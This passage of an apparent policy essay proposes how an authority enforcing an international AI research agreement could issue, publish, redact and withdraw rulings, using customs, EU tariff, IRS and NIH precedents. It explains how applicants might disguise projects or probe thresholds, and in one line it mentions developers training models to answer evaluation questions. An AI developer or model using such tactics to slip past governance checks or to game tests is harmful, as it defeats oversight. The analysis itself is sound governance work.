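Customs must publish each ruling or open it to inspection within 90 days. *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (2024) drew its test cases from 215,474 rulings in the agency's public database. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Extension; Administrative Rulings* (2025) estimates that applicants send 3,628 requests a year to its commodity specialists and 262 to headquarters. The total is close to the hypothetical 3,500 questions about AI research, so an office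 can evidently publish rulings at that rate. Customs expects applicants to spend 20 hours on each request, five times the State Department's estimate for its own form.

A large archive of rulings is harder to use when some have been revoked. *HSCodeComp* (2025), a test of AI agents on tariff classification, found numerous revoked rulings in the customs database, so an agent that searches it has to work out which ones are still valid. According to the official description in *CBP Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS)*, the database links rulings to the later ones that modified or revoked them. An AI authority would need such links from the start, especially if a program searched old rulings for the reviewers.

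### How little weight courts owe a ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Mead Corp* (2001) concerned day planners, which were ring binders with a calendar and pages for notes and addresses. Customs let Mead's planners in duty-free from 1989 until January 1993, when it reclassified them as bound diaries with a 4% duty. Its first letter explained very little. After Mead protested, headquarters wrote a careful second letter but never published it. That letter discussed dictionary definitions of "diary".

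The government argued that judges should accept any reasonable classification by the agency. The court disagreed by eight votes to one. It pointed out that 46 customs offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 rulings a year, most with little or no reasoning, and that the agency didn't treat them as conclusive for third parties. It concluded that judges should respect a ruling only as far as they find it persuasive, considering its thoroughness, its logic, the agency's expertise and its consistency with other rulings. When the case went back to the appeals court, that court found the ruling unpersuasive and Mead won.

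Beline, Ellis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Trade Special?* that a Supreme Court decision that year ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency's expertise can still help to persuade a judge. Even before that decision, the trade court decided customs classification disputes afresh, on evidence presented to it.

An AI authority could bind itself and the domestic enforcement agency, but an American judge could still interpret the word "dramatically" differently. A consistent series of reasoned rulings would have the best chance of influencing that judge. Writing the reasons would add only modestly to the authority's workload. If reviewers spent two extra hours explaining each of 3,500 rulings a year, the authority would need 7,000 more hours, or between four and five more staff.

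### European rulings and shopping for answers

Customs authorities in the European Union issue similar rulings, called binding tariff information. According to the European Commission (2019), a ruling from any member state binds customs authorities in all of them. Rulings last three years, though those issued before May 2016 lasted six.

The ruling also binds the importer who asked for it, who must quote it in customs declarations. This discourages "BTI shopping", in which an importer asks several countries about the same goods and uses the most favourable answer. Before May 2016 a ruling bound only the authorities, so an importer could ignore an unfavourable one. EU law also bars the same holder from applying again for the same goods. Shopping apparently remains a concern, because the European Commission's *Release of revised guidelines for the Binding Tariff Information process* (2025)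 lists preventing it among the purposes of the guidance.

The draft agreement has a single Research Controls division, which removes the simplest form of forum shopping. But a group with members in Berlin and Boston could file twice under different names, or ask each country's domestic agency to explain the categories and then act on the more permissive explanation. The division could limit this by indexing requests by method as well as by applicant. It would also have to make a refusal binding on everyone who took part in the project, including a collaborator who didn't sign the form.

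### Withdrawing a ruling that people have relied on

Customs can change a ruling less than 60 days old by writing to the person who received it. To change an older ruling, it must publish a proposal and take comments for 30 days, and it normally must announce a decision within the next 30. The change takes effect 60 days after the decision is announced, although an importer who prefers the new classification can use it at once. If officials take all the time available, the ruling's holder has about 120 days' warning.

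The final notice also revokes any other ruling on substantially identical goods, even if the notice doesn't list it. During the comment period, the agency asks people with such rulings to come forward. A company that doesn't read the Customs Bulletin could therefore lose its ruling without knowing. An AI authority that indexed its rulings by method could instead write to every affected group.

Even an importer without a ruling can sometimes claim this notice if Customs has treated its goods the same way for two years, but not when the question is whether the goods may enter the country. This distinction makes sense, because the government loses only money when an importer underpays duty for a few months. A wrongly cleared optimiser is more like dangerous goods, because in 120 days the imaging group could run its two-week project eight times and publish the code.

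Europe's tariff rules have a different weakness as a model for AI research. Revenue's *Binding Tariff Information (BTI)*, guidance from the Irish tax authority, explains that a ruling can lapse early when tariff codes change or the EU's Court of Justice decides otherwise. Revenue may then let the holder keep using it for up to six months to honour binding contracts. If a research group under contract for a computing cluster got the same extension, six more months of experiments could do the damage that withdrawing the ruling was meant to prevent.

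A safer rule for AI would protect the group's money and past work but not let the experiments continue. The sample ruling already requires the imaging group to stop when the research categories change, but it doesn't cover mistakes by the reviewers. The authority could suspend the work as soon as it finds a serious mistake, give the group a hearing within ten working days, and repay wasted computing costs if the group had described its plan honestly. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the whole project's 2,688 chip-hours would cost about $8,000, but compensating a doctoral student for a lost year would be much harder.

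### Tax rulings that nobody may cite

The US Internal Revenue Service publishes its private letter rulings with names and identifying details removed. Congress required this in 1976, but it also barred anyone from using or citing a letter as precedent unless Treasury regulations allow it. A letter protects the taxpayer who asked for it, but the agency can decide the next taxpayer's identical case differently.

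Tax lawyers read the letters anyway, because they show how officials think. A letter to somebody else can also help a taxpayer avoid a penalty, since the regulations list such letters among the authorities that can support a position on a tax return. When the agency wants to set a general rule, it publishes a revenue ruling, which other taxpayers with the same facts can usually rely on.

This arrangement would let an AI reviewer answer the imaging group without worrying about how the next 50 applicants might use the answer. But two groups with the same optimiser could receive opposite answers with no explanation. The authority could avoid that if it kept banning other applicants from citing its answers but required its own staff to search for similar cases and explain any difference in the answers. It could publish an answer as a general rule after a second group of reviewers had checked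 it.

### Questions an authority should refuse

The Internal Revenue Service also publishes an annual list of questions it will not rule on. Some entries are permanent, others cover questions it won't ordinarily answer, and some last until the agency finishes studying an issue. It ordinarily refuses questions mainly about facts, such as the market value of a property, and it doesn't rule on alternative versions of a planned transaction. Customs refuses questions that are essentially hypothetical, concern a completed transaction, or are already before the trade courts.

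A ban on hypothetical questions could shut out AI researchers altogether if officials read it as the State Department did when Daniel Bernstein asked about encryption. Customs refuses hypothetical questions but readily rules on goods that have not yet arrived, which is a more useful distinction. The imaging group has a named cluster, a start date and a written method, so its project is planned rather than hypothetical.

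Some AI questions belong on a list of those the authority will not answer. One is whether the optimiser would save more than half the computation on a leading model. Nobody can say, so the authority should rule on the plan but decline to certify the forecast. It should also refuse to say whether inspectors would notice a particular way of spreading a training run across several sites. Questions about finished research should go to the secure channel that the draft agreement requires for inadvertent discoveries.

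A researcher might also ask for the largest saving that would not count as "dramatic". The question is reasonable, but the authority should answer it in general guidance that everyone can read. If one applicant could file the same project repeatedly with different expected savings, six answers would locate a hidden limit between 30% and 80% to within one percentage point, since each answer halves the remaining range.

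Officials could use such a list to avoid awkward subjects. If the authority declared all optimisers "under study", the imaging group would face a ban that nobody had openly decided to impose. A company that can't get a tax ruling can still take a lawyer's advice and risk some money, but a researcher who risks prison would probably give up. The authority should therefore give a reason and an end date for each entry, and specify what people may do in the meantime.

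### Two records that give little guidance

The State Department posts its commodity jurisdiction determinations online, but each entry is little more than a label. In the extract that Glynn shows exporters, the whole description of one hydraulic test stand is "Hydraulic Power Unit for Pressure and Flow", followed by the classification EAR99 and a date. A company that makes a slightly more powerful stand can't tell whether officials cared about the pressure, the original purpose or something else. Glynn warns that this may make the published determinations of little use. Applicants can also use the request form to object to publication.

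Appendix D of the NIH Guidelines lists "major actions", the individual permissions that NIH has granted since the early years of the system. It now has more than a hundred entries. The first permitted scientists to clone the foot-and-mouth disease virus in bacteria at Plum Island, a federal laboratory for animal diseases off the coast of New York. The second allowed the transfer of certain clones of virus segments to Genentech, a company in California, for further work at the lowest containment level.

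Both decisions may have been sound, since a segment of a virus is not an infectious virus. But the entries record what NIH allowed and rarely give its reasons, so a committee reading them decades later can't easily tell which facts mattered. Someone who read only the main rules would miss the permissions.

A later provision of the Guidelines handles this better. NIH may let an experiment skip the full top-tier review if it is equivalent to one the agency's director has already approved. The new experiment must not differ substantively from the old one, and no new information may have emerged that would change the safety assessment. An AI authority could adopt both conditions almost word for word. A January ruling on a method for training small models may be a poor guide in June if someone has since shown that the method works on large ones.

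### How four reasonable rulings could clear restricted work

Precedents can change a rule without anyone deciding to change it. In the following invented sequence, each applicant improves on the optimiser in the previous ruling and expects to save another 30%. The reviewers apply the wording of the November 2025 draft.

| Ruling | Project | Why the reviewer clears it | Computation needed, compared with AdamW |
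|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An optimiser for models that find tumours in scans | The work is medical, and a 30% saving isn't dramatic | 70% |
| 2 | An improved version for a model that reads scans and drafts the radiologist's report | The work is still medical, and the method resembles the one in ruling 1 | 49% |
| 3 | A further version for a language model trained on medical records and textbooks | Ruling 2 allowed a model that writes text | 34% |
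| 4 | A further version for a language model trained on general web pages, as the first stage of a medical assistant | Ruling 3 allowed a language model, and only the data are different | 24% |

The fourth project develops a general-purpose language model with an optimiser that needs 76% less computation than AdamW. A reviewer with no earlier rulings to compare would probably find the request restricted, but one who reviews the projects in sequence sees only a further 30% saving and a change of data.

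The example assumes that the four savings combine fully and carry over from images to text, though savings from real optimisers often don't. But the sequence works without any applicant lying or any reviewer making an obvious mistake. The reviewers go wrong because each compares the request with the latest ruling instead of the agreement. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described a similar process in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), noting that people often tolerate small changes whose total they would have rejected.

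All four projects could stay below 10²² operations, so the computing limits might not expose the problem. The two governments would also have reason to object, because a series of rulings could change the research categories without the Executive Council considering the change.

Rulings can drift toward refusal too. If one reviewer refuses a language model project with a 60% saving, the next can more easily refuse one with a 45% saving, and eventually someone refuses the tumour project. This drift would be harder to detect, because refused projects produce no results that could show they were harmless.

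### Reasons, expiry dates and codification

If reviewers stated their reasons, they would interrupt the sequence early. Suppose ruling 1 explains that the project is unrestricted because its models can't process language and its optimiser saves less than 50% compared with a tuned AdamW. The second applicant's model writes text and its optimiser saves 51%, so neither reason applies. The reviewer might still clear the project, but would have to find new reasons in the agreement. The fixed comparison with AdamW matters most, because it prevents each applicant from using the last cleared method as the baseline.

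If a ruling stops counting as precedent after six months and the four requests arrive four months apart, each applicant after the first can still cite the previous ruling, so the sequence continues exactly as in the table. To prevent this, a ruling that depends on an earlier one should expire as precedent on the same day as the earlier one. Ruling 2, issued in month four, would then expire as precedent in month six along with ruling 1, and the third applicant would have nothing to cite in month eight. The second group could still rely on its own ruling for the full twelve months.

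Codification means turning accumulated rulings into a general rule and retiring them as precedents. Twice a year, staff who had not written the rulings could compare all those on optimisers with each other and with the agreement. After ruling 2, they would see that a method cleared for scans was now being used to produce text. They might draft a rule that the medical exemption doesn't cover a training method once somebody tests it on language, publish the draft for comment, and withdraw both rulings as precedents.

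The staff could also compound the reviewers' mistakes by writing them into the general rule. If they waited until after ruling 4 to write it, they might feel obliged to defend all four decisions. The authority could check for this by giving a sample of requests to reviewers who have not seen earlier rulings. If those reviewers kept refusing projects that their colleagues had cleared, the precedents would have moved away from the agreement.

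If the authority found the problem late, it could withdraw rulings 2, 3 and 4 and protect the groups from punishment for earlier work, but it could not recover an optimiser they had already published.

### What evaders could learn from a ruling

A published refusal shows readers which methods experts took seriously. In the earlier example, 5% of all requests were for restricted projects, but among requests flagged by two independent reviewers the share was 77%. If the authority refused only those flagged requests, a reader who learned of a refused optimiser could raise their estimate of the chance that it was a real advance from 5% to 77%. Someone with a hidden cluster and little time would naturally test the refused methods first.

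A list of refusals would probably be a weaker guide to which methods work than it appears, because experts are poor at predicting this and many of the refused methods might fail. Even so, a description detailed enough for others to test a method could do harm whether or not the reviewers were right about it.

Applicants can learn from favourable rulings how close a project can come to the limit. This is mostly harmless, because a researcher who reads that savings below 50% are acceptable and designs a project to save 45% is obeying the rule. The problem is applicants who describe their projects falsely. If a ruling explains that reviewers recognised a disguised language model by its vocabulary file, the next applicant who disguises one will remove the file. The authority should therefore publish its legal reasons but keep its methods for checking facts secret.

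The draft agreement would limit publication, since a full account of a refused method could itself violate Article VIII. Scher and colleagues mention a related American precedent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies order inventors not to disclose or even use an invention described in a patent application. They note that the government has issued hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography.

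### Redaction, delay and summaries

Customs gives applicants some control over what it publishes. They can mark trade secrets in a request and explain how disclosure would hurt them. If the agency disagrees, it must tell them before it issues the ruling, and they then have ten working days to withdraw the request. Even if they do, the agency keeps the documents and may send its views to the officers who will handle the goods.

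Redaction, or deleting sensitive details, works well for tax rulings because the parties' names rarely affect the legal reasoning. In a ruling on an optimiser, the sensitive detail often decides the case. If the authority removed the update rule and the expected saving from the imaging group's ruling, the rest would be about as informative as the State Department's entry on the test stand. In a small field, readers might also identify the group from its cluster and its collection of scans.

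Delaying publication keeps a ruling's details intact but makes readers wait for them. Tax applicants can already ask the Internal Revenue Service to hold back a letter for a limited period while the transaction is incomplete. The imaging group plans to publish six months after its last run, and the authority could release the ruling on the same day. But if every ruling stayed secret for six months, an office issuing 3,500 a year would have about 1,750 unpublished rulings at any time, known to reviewers but not to applicants. The authority should at least be barred from citing an unpublished ruling against anyone. Delay also does little to reduce the risk of publishing a refused method, which may be just as dangerous six months later.

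An abstract summary describes the kind of project and the reasons without explaining the method. For the imaging group, it might read:

> A university group may test a new optimiser on image models with up to 300 million parameters. The project is unrestricted because the models cannot process language, the expected saving is below 50% compared with a tuned AdamW, and the group will not release the method before a further review. This reasoning does not apply to models that read or write text.

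Another medical group could learn a good deal from this summary without being able to build the optimiser from it. But whoever writes the summary might leave out a fact that mattered. The authority could test its summaries by giving the same new requests to two groups of reviewers, one with the full earlier ruling and the other with only the summary. If the two groups often disagreed, the summaries would need more detail.

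The best combination seems to be releasing summaries at once and the full text of favourable rulings after the researchers publish. For refusals, the authority could publish the number issued and the general grounds, while appeal reviewers, judges and auditors with clearance read the complete files. Outsiders still could not judge whether a particular refusal was right without seeing the files, and an applicant forbidden to discuss the method could hardly ask other scientists for support.

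The American government has so far published much less than this about its own reviews of AI models. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework even when asked. Officials may have good reason to hide test questions that a developer could train a model to answer, but that would not justify hiding which models the framework covers or what happens after a poor result. A developer needs to know both before deciding whether to ask for a review.
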